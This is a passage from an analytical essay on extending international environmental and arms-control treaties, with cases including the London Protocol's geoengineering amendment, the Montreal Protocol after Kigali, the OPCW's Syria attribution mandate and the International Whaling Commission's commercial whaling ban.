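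The parties could not have made the 2013 change through the existing annexes because it adds a new article and two new annexes. Under Article 22, new annexes follow the same slow procedure as amendments to articles. The new article covers *marine geoengineering*, meaning deliberate, large-scale and potentially harmful intervention in natural processes at sea. One annex lists the controlled techniques, and the other explains how to assess proposals. Ocean fertilisation is the only technique listed so far, and the amendment would allow it only for legitimate research.

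Companies have moved on to other techniques, some in order to sell carbon credits. The parties have considered adding several more techniques to the amendment, including ways of making seawater more alkaline so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide. They disagree over whether they can change an amendment that isn't yet in force.

They have therefore gone back to decisions. PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026) reports that in October 2026 they adopted frameworks for assessing research on ocean fertilisation, adding alkaline substances, and sinking plant matter to store its carbon. These give detailed guidance to governments that want to control such projects, but a government that doesn't can still point out that the ban is not binding.

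### Setting the threshold for an amendment or protocol

The Kigali Amendment took effect much faster because it needed only 20 ratifications, about a tenth of the membership. It reached 20 in November 2017, more than a year before 1 January 2019, the earliest starting date the parties had set. A two-thirds rule would have required 132 ratifications, which the Amendment did not reach until the 2020s.

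The Montreal Protocol's parties have set the threshold for entry into force at 20 ratifications in each amendment since 1990. The London Protocol's parties can't choose a threshold for each amendment, because the Protocol itself fixes it. Even a threshold of 20 would have been too high for the carbon dioxide amendment. The Kigali Amendment also gave states a reason to join, because a ban on trading HFCs with states that stay out is due in 2033. That ban depended on 70 ratifications, which the Amendment passed long ago. A state that stays out of the London export amendment loses nothing unless it wants to trade in carbon dioxide.

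With a low threshold, an amendment can enter into force while most of the problem remains outside it. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol dealt with this in 1987 by requiring only 11 ratifications, but from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals. The Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, less than 16 months after its adoption. A weighted threshold is useful when a few large producers matter more than the number of states, but it also lets those producers, if they act together, prevent the rule from taking effect.

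Writing a protocol lets states choose new thresholds and a new structure, but it can take years to enter into force and leave the original treaty operating alongside it. The London Protocol needed 26 states to enter into force, at least 15 of them parties to the London Convention, and took more than nine years to get them. It replaces the Convention only between states that belong to both. Greece, Malta, Poland, Portugal and the United States have joined the Convention but not the Protocol. Thirty years after negotiators finished the Protocol, both treaties still operate, and the Protocol has stricter rules on what may be dumped at sea.

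### The dispute over consent

Lawyers disagree about how far the parties to a treaty may extend it at their meetings without asking each state to consent again. Those who favour flexibility describe treaties as *living instruments*, whose meaning can develop with circumstances. In 2000 the legal scholars Robin Churchill and Geir Ulfstein argued that the regular meetings set up by environmental treaties work much like international organisations, and so have implied powers to do what their treaties' purposes require. On this view, a state that joins a treaty with a yearly meeting and a broad aim has already consented to some expansion of the treaty's scope.

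Efficiency is the other argument for flexibility. The London parties know more about geoengineering than they did in 2013, but the amendment they adopted that year still covers only one technique and has not entered into force. If dozens of parliaments must approve every update, the problem will often have changed by the time the law takes effect.

However, in many countries parliament has to approve a treaty before the government can ratify it. If government officials at treaty meetings can later agree that the text covers something new, they can create duties that parliament never saw. Germany's Constitutional Court considered this problem in 2001, when a party in parliament complained that the government had accepted a new strategic concept for NATO without parliament's approval. The judges sided with the government because they saw the concept as a development of the existing treaty,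 but they added that the government would need parliament's consent to go beyond the programme that parliament had approved.

An American federal appeals court took a stricter line in 2006. The Natural Resources Defense Council had argued that the government's exemptions for methyl bromide broke conditions the Montreal Protocol's parties had set in their decisions. The court treated those decisions as political commitments that it could not enforce. If it enforced them, it reasoned, an international body would be making American law, which might be unconstitutional. So even where a treaty expressly leaves a matter to its parties, their decision may have no force in a national court until the legislature or a regulator acts.

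Defenders of consent also worry that a government that has seen one treaty stretched to cover a new problem may refuse to join the next, or insist on a veto over every decision. This is plausible but hard to demonstrate, since governments rarely give such a concern as their main reason.

The case for flexibility depends on what the new rule does. It is strong when the parties update a list for its intended purpose, or permit something that only willing states will use. It is much weaker when they impose a costly duty that a legislature could not have foreseen when it approved the treaty. The Basel plastics change imposed a real burden on exporters, but the Convention had included an annex procedure with an opt-out from the start. The proposed charge on ships' emissions also uses a lawful annex procedure, but several governments have reasonably argued that paying into a global fund is a bigger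 step than adopting a technical standard.

A country can sometimes take the fast international route and still have its parliament vote on it. Germany did this in March 2026, when its parliament approved the 2019 resolution on provisional application together with the 2009 amendment.

### A rule for choosing

A sound rule is to choose the simplest route that binds the states whose conduct matters and that their courts and parliaments will accept for a duty that demanding. Applying it means considering together how urgent the problem is, how much the duty demands, and how many states have to comply.

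If the new duty demands little and the treaty's words plausibly cover the problem, a shared interpretation or a decision by the parties is enough, and waiting for states to ratify an amendment or protocol would waste years. The parties should record the interpretation in a text that none of them opposes, because even one formal objection makes the interpretation much easier to challenge.

An annex change is the best choice when the treaty already has a suitable list and the new item needs the same treatment as the items on it. Before relying on one, a negotiator should find out which states might opt out by objecting and how much of the problem they cause, which matters more than how many of them there are. If three of 180 parties opt out, the rule still covers 98 per cent of the harm when those three cause 2 per cent of it, but only 40 per cent when they cause 60 per cent.

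A costly or unfamiliar duty needs an amendment or a protocol even when time is short, because a lighter instrument is unlikely to last once a government finds the duty expensive. Where the treaty allows it, the threshold for entry into force should be a fixed number of ratifications, so that new members don't raise it, or a share of production if a few states dominate it. The text should also allow later tightening by adjustment, so that governments don't have to ratify each step. Where two or three willing states can do all that is needed, as with carbon dioxide exports, they can apply an amendment provisionally without waiting for the others to ratify it.

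The choice is hardest when the problem is urgent, the obligation is demanding and nearly every large state has to comply, because no single route meets all three conditions. The parties can adopt a binding amendment and, at the same meeting, a decision for immediate use that has an expiry date. The London parties did not do this for ocean fertilisation, and 18 years after their first resolution they are still writing guidance for a ban that only nine states have accepted.

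## Estimating what the host will lose

Even when the legal route is sound, adding a new problem can set back the host regime's existing work, because it uses up some of the limited time, money and patience of its delegates, staff and advisers. A general "burden" is hard to check, so it is better to estimate six kinds of loss separately and to decide in advance what evidence would reveal each one.

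| What the host may lose | Observable sign |
|---|---|
| Attention | The new problem takes up a growing share of agenda items, meeting hours and decisions |
| Money | Funds or staff per task fall, even if the total rises |
| Expertise | Advisers report that they have no method or no qualified members for a question |
| Agreement | Votes replace consensus, or meetings end without a decision |
| Legitimacy | Parties argue that the body has no right to deal with the subject |
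| Membership | Parties leave, or stop paying and attending |

Totals can hide losses, because a host can grow and still have less for each task. If a secretariat with 20 staff for two tasks takes on a third task and four more staff, it grows by 20 per cent, but the average per task falls from ten people to eight. A host can also suffer one kind of loss without another. The quarrel over access to medicines, for example, damaged the WTO's legitimacy without driving any member out. Each sign of loss also needs a baseline. To judge whether an attachment led to more votes, one has to know how often the members voted before it and what else they were quarrelling about.

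### Why organisations expand anyway

*The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), by the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, argues that international officials do more than carry out governments' wishes. Officials have authority because people see them as neutral experts, and they use it to define problems, often as ones their own organisation can treat. When a programme fails, they tend to conclude that they need to control more of the conditions around it. Barnett and Finnemore's later book, *Rules for the World* (2004), includes the International Monetary Fund as an example. Governments founded it to help countries through shortages of foreign currency. Its economists came to believe that these shortages depended on public budgets, banks and much else in the domestic economy, so they attached conditions on those subjects to its loans.

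Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the World Bank, put more of the responsibility on governments. In *The World Bank's Mission Creep* (2001), she described how they kept giving the Bank new goals without the means to meet them. Each goal was worthwhile, so nobody had a strong reason to refuse it, but together the goals were more than one organisation could manage.

A crisis in another field can have the same effect. Nina Hall's *Displacement, Development, and Climate Change* (2016) compares three agencies that were founded for other purposes and later took up climate change. The International Organization for Migration, which depends largely on government funding for individual projects, took up the subject readily. The UN refugee agency was more hesitant. Its authority rests on a convention whose definition of a refugee generally excludes people who flee droughts or floods.

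Each explanation suggests a check. If the secretariat is the main promoter of an attachment, governments should ask outsiders whether its staff can do the work. If governments are promoting it, they should commit the money along with the task. If it follows a crisis, they should ask whether the task will end when the crisis does. But expansion isn't always creep. Governments control the budget and can refuse, so an organisation may grow simply because its members want more from it.

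### Naming the attackers in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members. Its inspectors check that members destroy their chemical weapons and don't make more. From 2014 an OPCW mission also investigated whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but it had no mandate to identify the attacker. A joint team with the United Nations had that mandate from 2015 until November 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council.

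In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, and in April a chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, Syria. Britain and its allies then called a special conference of the OPCW's members. On 27 June the conference voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Supporters saw this as part of enforcing the ban. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign responsibility, and that a majority was rewriting the Convention. The supporters could not have passed a formal amendment, because a single negative vote would have defeated it.

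The dispute soon spread to the budget, which members had usually adopted by consensus. In November 2018 they adopted the 2019 budget, which included money for the new investigators, by 99 votes to 27. They also rejected, by 82 to 30, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a group to examine the new mandate. A year later the 2020 budget passed by 106 to 19. The OPCW kept its funding and opposition to the budget shrank, but consensus had not returned. The review conferences of 2018 and 2023 both ended without an agreed final document, unlike those of 2008 and 2013.

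The new mandate didn't cause all of this. Members had voted to remove the organisation's director-general in 2002. In November 2016 its 41-member council condemned the use of chemical weapons in Syria by 28 votes to 4, with 9 abstentions. By the 2023 conference, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had divided the members further. The 2018 decision is best seen as extending an existing dispute to the budget, on which every member had to take a side each year.

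Supporters can also point out that by early 2023 the investigators had attributed attacks on three Syrian towns, including Douma, to the Syrian air force. No state left the Convention over the decision. The older work continued too, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stocks that members had declared. The OPCW therefore lost mainly legitimacy and agreement among its members. Refusing the task would have done harm too, since many of the 82 states would have doubted the value of the ban if the OPCW could not identify who broke it.

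### The ozone fund before and after Kigali

The Multilateral Fund gives an unusually clear record of money, because the parties to the Montreal Protocol set its size every three years.

| Period | Total | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | $507.5 million | Mostly new contributions |
| 2018–2020 | $540 million | Mostly new contributions |
| 2021–2023 | $540 million | Mostly new contributions |
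| 2024–2026 | $965 million | About half carried over |
| 2027–2029 | $695 million | $360 million new, $335 million carried over |

The jump to $965 million overstates what the Fund gained from taking on HFCs. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) explains that about half of that total was money the Fund had not spent in the previous period, mainly because of the pandemic. New money came to roughly $480 million and has since fallen by about a quarter. The latest total is 37 per cent above the last one before Kigali. American consumer prices have risen by more than a third since then, so the Fund can buy about as much as it could in 2016, but it now has to pay for two groups of chemicals.

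The Ozone Secretariat describes the new package as adequate for both. But it had good reason to welcome a deal reached in the early hours of a Saturday morning, and the Protocol's own experts had estimated a much greater need. The pressure should eventually ease, because the experts' estimates, reported by allAfrica, fall to $1.1–1.3 billion for 2030–2032 and $600–700 million for 2033–2035, after the deadline for ending HCFCs.

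A different and much smaller trust fund pays for the Secretariat and the meetings. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that for 2026 the parties approved a budget of $5.9 million but contributions of only $5.4 million, with reserves covering the rest. The Secretariat has warned that on present trends the reserves will fall below the required level by 2031. HFCs account for little of this shortfall. Australia blamed a long freeze on contributions, members that don't pay, and decisions that cost more than the budget allowed. Some of those decisions concern HFCs, but a treaty limited to ozone would also have had members that don't pay.

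### The agenda and the experts

The agenda for the preparatory talks in November 2025 had 15 items, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). Three dealt only with HFCs: unexplained emissions of HFC-23, national work on the Kigali Amendment, and its ratification. Several others, such as the Fund and atmospheric monitoring, covered both old and new chemicals. The number of items alone doesn't measure how much work Kigali added, because HFCs had already taken up the parties' time during the seven years of negotiation.

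Compliance cases are a better measure. The 2025 meeting took decisions on six countries that had broken limits or were returning to compliance. Four cases concerned HFCs and two concerned HCFCs. The committee that examines such cases now meets for two days instead of one. It would have had no HFC cases without the Kigali Amendment, so that part of its workload results directly from the attachment.

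The technology panel is under more strain. It relies on over 150 volunteers, who write up to 18 reports a year, and the leaders of its technical committees confer online as often as once a week. One delegate wondered whether the panels and the Secretariat risked a "collective burnout". HFCs added refrigerants, equipment and energy efficiency to the experts' work, which still includes older subjects such as halon 1301, an ozone-depleting fire suppressant. Aircraft now in production will need halon 1301 for at least 50 years, but the experts expect supplies to run out around 2035.

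Governments also appear to be asking the panel for work beyond its expertise. In 2025 several delegations wanted it to estimate the cost of digital tools for servicing cooling equipment. The panel warned that it lacked the information, but the parties told it to take such tools into account. In July 2026 the panel reported that it had no method for costing them and had left them out.

### Procedural trouble in 2025 and 2026

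The 2025 meeting ended after midnight because of a dispute over one seat on the compliance committee. Some eastern European states wanted to exclude five Central Asian countries from their regional group, and the group could not agree on a candidate. Czechia nominated itself. Russia objected that only regional groups could nominate candidates, although the rules did not forbid a country from nominating itself.

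The parties postponed the choice, which had nothing to do with HFCs, to a special meeting in July 2026. According to the Ozone Secretariat's draft record, the Protocol's executive secretary warned that a vote there would be the parties' first failure to reach consensus in 40 years. The group agreed on Azerbaijan, Uzbekistan gave up its rival claim, and the parties approved the choice without a vote. The special meeting lasted about an hour.

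The dispute over HFC-23 does come from the attachment. The Protocol's scientists estimated that 30–50 per cent of the unexplained emissions came from eastern China. One delegation wanted the 2025 decision to mention the region, but others had the reference removed. China replied that it was working with researchers to find the sources, and asked why other countries weren't investigating their own. Some delegates feared that a long dispute would destroy trust among the parties. But chemicals the Protocol already controlled can cause the same trouble. Unreported emissions of CFC-11 did so between 2013 and 2019, although the parties resolved that case faster.

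The parties also argued about the limits of the mandate. In 2025 some delegates objected to a request for emissions data on feedstocks because they said such emissions belonged to the climate convention. The parties dropped the request but could not agree on the rest of the decision. In 2026 they again failed to agree on stronger licensing, which many developing countries feared would give them extra duties. They also failed to agree on monitoring stations, partly because they could not settle the arrangements for host countries. Licensing and monitoring concern ozone-depleting chemicals as well as HFCs, so governments might have had similar disputes without the Amendment.

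Membership has held up best. The 22 states that have not ratified the Amendment are still parties to the Protocol, and not all of them oppose the Amendment. Yemen told the 2025 meeting that it wanted to ratify but couldn't because of a coup.

HFCs have added compliance cases, expert work, demands on the Fund and one bitter dispute. Much of the regime's recent trouble comes from the fight over regional groups and the unpaid contributions, which HFCs didn't cause.

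### What a nearly finished host can gain

The parties were nearing the end of their main task when they took on HFCs. A treaty at that stage may lose its funding and its best people before the work is done, and a new problem can help it keep both. In 2023, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*, the parties intended a significant portion of the record replenishment for work on global temperatures. That money would have been hard to raise for the ozone layer alone.

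Some of the new work directly serves the old purpose. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the Fund is helping 127 developing countries survey their stores of used or unwanted gases and plan for their disposal. These stores include ozone-depleting gases as well as HFCs. New monitoring stations would also detect both kinds of gas. The European Union has been trying to raise €4.5 million for at least three stations, partly because of concern about HFC-23.

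A sceptic would reply that a treaty body doesn't need to last for ever. If its work is done, governments can close it and spend the money elsewhere, and its staff are poor judges of whether they should. A new purpose taken on for the sake of survival can also displace the old one, as happened in the Whaling Commission. The argument from relevance is therefore convincing only when the original problem still needs attention. The ozone layer does, because it will take decades to recover and someone has to notice if banned production resumes. A host whose old duties have ended has much less to lose from an attachment, but there is also less reason to keep it open to take on a new problem.

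### Safeguards

A separate budget line shows whether the guest is taking money from the host's older work. When the ozone parties let the Secretariat spend $100,000 from its reserves on monitoring in 2026, they required it to keep the reserves above a minimum. In June 2026 the Multilateral Fund's executive committee created a separate source of money for pilot stations. These arrangements limit how much the new work can take, but the Fund's $695 million has no fixed division between HCFCs and HFCs. A fixed division would protect the 2030 deadline, but it could cause waste, since a factory that gives up HCFCs may need help to avoid HFCs at the same time.

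The OPCW's experience supports separation for a different reason. The regular budget paid for its investigators, so a government could oppose them only by voting against the whole organisation's funding. A voluntary fund might have kept the dispute out of the budget, but it would have made the investigators depend on the countries that already wanted Syria held responsible.

The evidence for **separate expert panels** is weaker. The ozone regime's committee on refrigeration already works as two groups of 20, and its leaders say this works extremely well, but the technology panel admitted that asking committees whether they needed reform might produce biased answers. Most members of both groups also work together on energy efficiency and the handling of used refrigerants, so a complete split could separate people who need each other. The Ozone Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal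 Protocol operations* (2026) gives governments information on the panels' work to help them consider changes to the panels' work cycles. In November the parties reorganised the committee on medical uses and chemicals, and cut reporting by the committees on methyl bromide and foams to once every two years. It is too early to know whether these changes will relieve the experts.

A review is a weak safeguard if the work continues by default. Governments created the UN refugee agency for three years in 1951, then renewed it repeatedly while its work spread far beyond Europe, and removed the time limit in 2003. An expiry date for the mandate is a stronger safeguard, but it gives power to whoever can block renewal. Russia used that power to end the joint investigations in Syria. The parties to a host treaty should therefore decide at the start what evidence they will examine, such as staff per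 task or missed deadlines, and how large a majority is needed to renew the new work.

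## When the new purpose displaces the old one: the International Whaling Commission

Separate budgets and panels can protect a host regime's old work only while most members still want that work done. Governments created the International Whaling Commission under a 1946 treaty to keep whaling going. Within forty years, a new majority had used the same treaty to ban commercial whaling, without changing the treaty's stated purpose.

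### A treaty for whalers

Fifteen states signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in Washington in December 1946. They agreed to conserve whale stocks "and thus make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". Under this wording, the purpose of conservation was to sustain the industry.

The detailed rules, such as catch limits and closed seasons, are in an annex called the Schedule. Each member of the Commission has one vote, and changing the Schedule takes three-quarters of the votes cast. A member that objects in time is exempt from the change. Under the convention, changes must be based on scientific findings and take the interests of the whaling industry into account. Any state may join, whether or not it hunts whales.

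For almost twenty years the members achieved neither aim. *The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission* (Andresen 1993) describes how they set a single Antarctic limit of 16,000 "blue whale units" a year. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. These weights reflected how much oil each species yielded. Whalers could fill the limit with any mix of species, so it protected none in particular. Three scientists had guessed at the number, and one of them recalled that the other two preferred 16,000 to 15,000 or 20,000 because it looked more reliable.

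The convention also barred the Commission from dividing the limit among countries or restricting the number of factory ships, so the fleets raced for the whales. Norway and the Netherlands left in 1959 in a dispute with the other whaling nations. Norway returned in 1960 and the Netherlands in 1962. Whalers killed about 66,000 whales worldwide in 1961. By 1965 the Antarctic catch had fallen to 4,500 units, and the fleets could no longer find enough whales to fill even their reduced limits. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) puts the total catch for the twentieth century at 2.9 million whales.

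The Commission improved as the industry shrank, until its members were doing roughly what the founders had promised. It brought in independent scientists in 1961, and in 1967 it set its first limit below the estimated sustainable yield. By 1976 every stock had its own limit. Under a new procedure, the Commission sorted stocks by their condition and stopped the hunting of the most depleted ones. The industry hardly mattered by then, with only Japan and the Soviet Union still whaling in the Antarctic and whales making up less than 0.2 per cent of the value of the world's marine catch by 1980.

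### How the majority changed

In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling, and environmental groups made the whale their best-known symbol. Members without whaling industries already outnumbered the whalers in the Commission, but they didn't have the three-quarters of the votes needed to adopt a halt. Some of the first new members made that majority harder to reach, because they were small whaling countries that the United States had pressed to join and accept the rules. Campaigners then persuaded other governments to join, mostly in developing countries with no history of whaling.

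The totals below, except the last, come from counting the dates in *Status of International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, the membership list kept by the US government.

| Date | Members |
|---|---|
| End of 1975 | 15 |
| End of 1979 | 23 |
| Vote on the ban, July 1982 | 39 |
| June 1983 | 41 |
| End of 1990 | 36 |
| End of 2000 | 40 |
| June 2006 | 70 |
| End of 2010 | 88 |
| October 2026 | 89 |

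On 23 July 1982 the Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from 1986. Four states had joined that month alone, the last, Antigua and Barbuda, two days before the vote. With seven votes against, the proposal needed at least 21 in favour, more than the Commission's whole membership in 1975.

Open membership made this possible. Under the Antarctic Treaty, by contrast, a state that joins gets a vote only if it does substantial research in Antarctica, and Andresen thinks such a rule would have kept the ban from passing. Joining was also cheap. By the end of the 1980s, 13 of the new members had failed to pay their fees, some had never paid, and only 27 members still had the right to vote. Fees are still modest. In 2022 the members contributed £1.56 million, or about £17,700 each on average. A government without whalers also gave up nothing by voting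 for the ban, and it could please voters who cared about the environment.

The three-quarters rule delayed the ban and then protected it. If 80 members vote, supporters need 60 votes to adopt a ban but only 21 to keep it. The 1982 decision called for a review by 1990 but set no expiry date, so the ban continues until three-quarters vote to lift it.

Supporters of whaling later took advantage of the commission's open membership too. Both sides recruited countries, and membership more than doubled between 2000 and 2010. In June 2006 a declaration that the ban was no longer necessary passed by 33 votes to 32. It had no legal effect, because a simple majority can't change the Schedule. Andresen, in *The Volatile Nature of the International Whaling Commission*, describes the two sides as about equal in size during that period, although opponents of whaling had seemed to be in complete control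 around 1990.

### Exemptions, research permits and exits

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the ban, so it did not bind them. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan gave way under American pressure. US law allowed the government to halve a country's fishing allocation in American waters if that country undermined a conservation agreement. In 1984 the United States promised not to use this power against Japan for three years, and Japan agreed to withdraw its objection. Japan ended commercial whaling in 1988. The United States later stopped all foreign fishing in its waters, so it had no allocations left to cut. Norway, which had kept its objection, resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

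Iceland had not objected to the ban, so it left the Commission in 1992. In 2001 it tried to return with a reservation exempting it from the ban. The Commission refused the reservation by 19 votes to none, with 16 members taking no part. Iceland rejoined in 2002, again with a reservation, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

Meanwhile the Commission's Scientific Committee had worked out how limited whaling could safely restart. Its Revised Management Procedure calculates a catch limit from surveys of a stock and records of past catches, and the limit is zero if the stock is below 54 per cent of its original size. In 1993 the committee's chairman resigned because the Commission would not adopt its advice. The Commission accepted the procedure a year later but has never used it to set a commercial limit, because members could not agree on the accompanying inspection rules. This is the clearest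 sign that the purpose had changed, because a majority that wanted the ban only to let stocks recover would have had a reason to use the procedure for stocks that had recovered.

In 1992 Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands founded the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission. Andresen thought it might grow from a supplement to the International Whaling Commission (IWC) into a real alternative. The new body still exists, but Norway never left the IWC and Iceland rejoined it.

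**Research whaling.** The convention lets a government permit its citizens to kill whales for scientific research. Japan started a research hunt in the Antarctic in 1987, as its commercial whaling was ending, and sold the meat. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010. On 31 March 2014 the Court ruled, by 12 votes to 4, that the permits for the Antarctic programme Japan was then running were not for purposes of scientific research.

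The judges accepted that the programme's activities could broadly count as research, but found that its design was not reasonable for its stated aims. Japan had planned to take about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year, and had given little thought to non-lethal methods. It caught far fewer than planned without revising its aims. The programme killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced limited scientific results.

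Neither side won the argument about the treaty's purpose. The Court called the treaty an evolving instrument and said that the Commission's decisions may emphasise one of the treaty's aims over the other but can't alter its object and purpose. Japan stopped the programme and began a new one in 2015, with a target of 333 minke whales a year.

**Japan's exit.** At the Commission's September 2018 meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, Japan proposed easier voting rules and a new committee on sustainable whaling, and lost by 41 votes to 27. The majority adopted the Florianópolis Declaration by 40 votes to 27, which states that commercial whaling is no longer a necessary economic activity and that the Commission should help whale populations recover to their levels before industrial whaling. The Declaration is not binding, but it openly states the purpose that the majority had been pursuing since 1982.

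Japan left the Commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. It now whales only in its own waters, so its departure ended the Antarctic hunt, which the Court's judgment had only interrupted. But the Commission's rules no longer apply to Japan, one of the three countries that whale commercially.

### Hobart, 2026

The Commission held its 70th meeting in Hobart, Australia, from 27 September to 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda, Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that Grenada, which was not a sponsor, withdrew it on the last day. CMC's *Petition calls on Antigua and Barbuda to support a ban* (2026) notes that similar resolutions were also withdrawn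 in 2022 and 2024. Antigua joined the Commission just in time for the vote on the commercial whaling ban and is now a leading opponent of it. It has never whaled commercially, and observers trace its position to aid from Japan.

A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic also failed, falling four votes short of the required three-quarters majority, according to the German news agency dpa. Greenpeace complained that Finland and Luxembourg, both supporters, were absent, though their two votes would not have been enough. dpa counted just over 60 member states at the meeting. Mongabay reported that all 89 attended, which is hard to reconcile with the absence of Finland and Luxembourg.

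Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded 39 votes for the South Atlantic whale sanctuary and 25 against in 2018. Stanway's *South Atlantic whale sanctuary plan blocked at international meeting* reports a 2024 vote of 40 to 14, when 42 votes in favor would have been enough. Japan's exit removed only one opponent, so most of the drop in opposing votes must come from members that stayed away, abstained or changed their minds. Attendance can therefore decide the result about as easily as persuasion.

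Another treaty body may be able to create the sanctuary without the Commission. Nicolas Entrup of the campaign group OceanCare, quoted by Digital Journal, wanted the parties to the UN convention on migratory species to create it, since they had already unanimously adopted an action plan for whales in the South Atlantic.

### The ban under the four tests

The ban passed the first test, adoption, in 1982, with four more votes than it needed given seven opponents. It now fails almost completely on the second test, whether the rule binds the states that matter. Norway has an objection, Iceland has a reservation and Japan has left the commission, so the ban binds none of the three countries that still whale commercially, though it does bind most of the countries that might start.

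Catches have fallen sharply, but most of the fall came before the ban, because whales had become scarce, demand had dropped and catch limits had tightened in the 1970s. Ian Hurd's *Almost Saving Whales* (2012) gives catches of 66,000 whales in 1961, 386 in 1989 and about 2,000 in 2008. In 2023 Norway, Japan and Iceland reported catching 825. Andresen believes that whaling in the 1980s would have been considerably larger without the Commission, though he allows that poor profits might have ended the race to catch whales anyway.

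Whale stocks also started to recover under earlier rules. Humpbacks off Brazil fell to about 450 in the 1950s. The Commission protected humpbacks in the southern hemisphere in 1963, and by 2019 the Brazilian population had returned to about 25,000, close to its original number. Antarctic blue whales, protected by the mid-1960s, numbered only about 2,300 in 1998, roughly 1 per cent of the original population. The 1982 ban probably helped by removing the risk that members would set limits too high again. It made less difference to species that were no longer hunted.

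Some species face dangers that no whaling ban can address. The population of the vaquita, a small Mexican porpoise, fell by more than 90 per cent between 1997 and 2016, to about 60 animals, because vaquitas drown in fishing nets. *Whales, Whaling, and the Warming Oceans* (Rieser 2009) counts at least 18 North Atlantic right whales lost to fishing gear since 1986 and 24 to ships since 1970, from a population of about 350.

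The fourth test is whether the host still does its original job, and the Commission does only half of it. It conserves whales and still sets catch limits for indigenous hunters, but it has given up developing the whaling industry.

Galletti Vernazzani, Burkhardt-Holm and colleagues (2017), in *Management and conservation at the International Whaling Commission*, analysed 13 of the Scientific Committee's reports. Between 1986 and 2012 the share of statements about conservation rose from 4.5 to 14.2 per cent, while the share about managing hunts fell from 13.4 to 4.3 per cent. But the majority was much slower to fund conservation than it had been to stop the old work. Only 9 per cent of the committee's funding in those reports went to conservation, half as much as to managing hunts, and most of the rest paid for basic research.

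### Captured, finished or successful?

In Andresen's account, outsiders took over the Commission. Campaigners recruited enough members to turn a "whaling club" into a "preservationist club", and the majority redefined the goal in practice without changing the legal text. He cites the UN's food and agriculture agency, which told the Commission in 1982 that there seemed to be no scientific case for a ban on all stocks and that moral grounds seemed to lie outside the Commission's remit. Andresen is Norwegian and warns readers that this may bias him.

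Opponents of whaling answered that nobody knew how many whales were left, and that the whales should have the benefit of the doubt. This argument was reasonable in 1982, after twenty years of disastrous limits. It became much weaker for the minke whale once the Scientific Committee had a cautious procedure and good surveys. High North News' *Researchers* puts the stock that Norway hunts at about 150,000, stable for two or three decades. For such a stock the case for the ban has to be moral, and though many people find that case convincing, the governments of 1946 didn't write it into their treaty.

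Hurd calls the regime a great success but doubts that the word still has a clear meaning. The ban created a strong norm against whaling, but it also pushed the remaining whalers out of the Commission's control. They found clauses that permitted what they wanted to do rather than simply ignoring the law, and each state ended up with its own set of duties.

Hurd's best evidence is a compromise that negotiators prepared between 2007 and 2010. Whaling countries would have accepted limits below their current catches, a South Atlantic sanctuary and an end to all objections. In return, the others would have given up the ban. The deal might have cut the yearly catch from about 2,000 to fewer than 1,000. It collapsed at the 2010 meeting in Morocco, after activists on both sides had attacked it. Hurd concludes that campaigners cared more about whether commercial whaling was legal than about how many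 whales were killed, so no catch limit could be a compromise between them. Opponents of whaling had a plausible reason to reject the deal, since a legal industry might have asked for higher limits later. But keeping the ban may have meant that about a thousand more whales were killed each year.

Peter Bridgewater of the Australian National University and his colleagues propose closing the Commission. In their view it has done its work, costs money that could do more elsewhere, and can't stop anyone from whaling. They would pass its remaining tasks to national governments and broader treaties, and they expect little new whaling because few people want whale meat. They may be right about demand, but their plan is weaker on the practical side because another body would have to take over the stock surveys and the limits for indigenous hunters. Closing the Commission would also free every country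 bound by the ban, although today's commercial whalers are not among them.

Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency, which campaigns against whaling, told Mongabay that the ban "literally saved the great whales from extinction". That is too strong, because humpbacks and blue whales were already protected before the ban. Defra, the British environment ministry, offers a more modest defence of the commission in *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*, citing ten active plans for threatened populations, training to reduce accidental catches in nets, and a new database of stranded animals. Nobody else coordinates this work worldwide, and it would be worth having even if the dispute over whaling ended.

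That may happen in the whaling countries before it happens in the Commission. Hurd expected domestic politics to matter more than further meetings, because the industry depends on subsidies to survive. dpa reports that Iceland's government plans to introduce a bill in spring 2027 that could permanently end commercial whaling in Icelandic waters.

### A replacement, not a second task

The Whaling Commission's new purpose contradicted its old one. Every whale the majority protected was one the industry could not catch, so neither side could succeed completely without leaving the other with nothing. No budget could have eased that conflict. The ozone parties, by contrast, could take on HFCs and still protect the ozone layer. Those two tasks compete for money and experts, and a larger budget would ease the strain.

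The two regimes also obtained consent differently. The Kigali Amendment makes the new duty explicit, and each government can decide whether to ratify it. The whaling countries never agreed to a new purpose. They could keep citing the 1946 text, as Japan did for decades, and be right about its contents. Rieser traces much of the deadlock to the fact that the movement behind the ban never settled whether the ban was meant to be permanent or to last only until stocks recovered.

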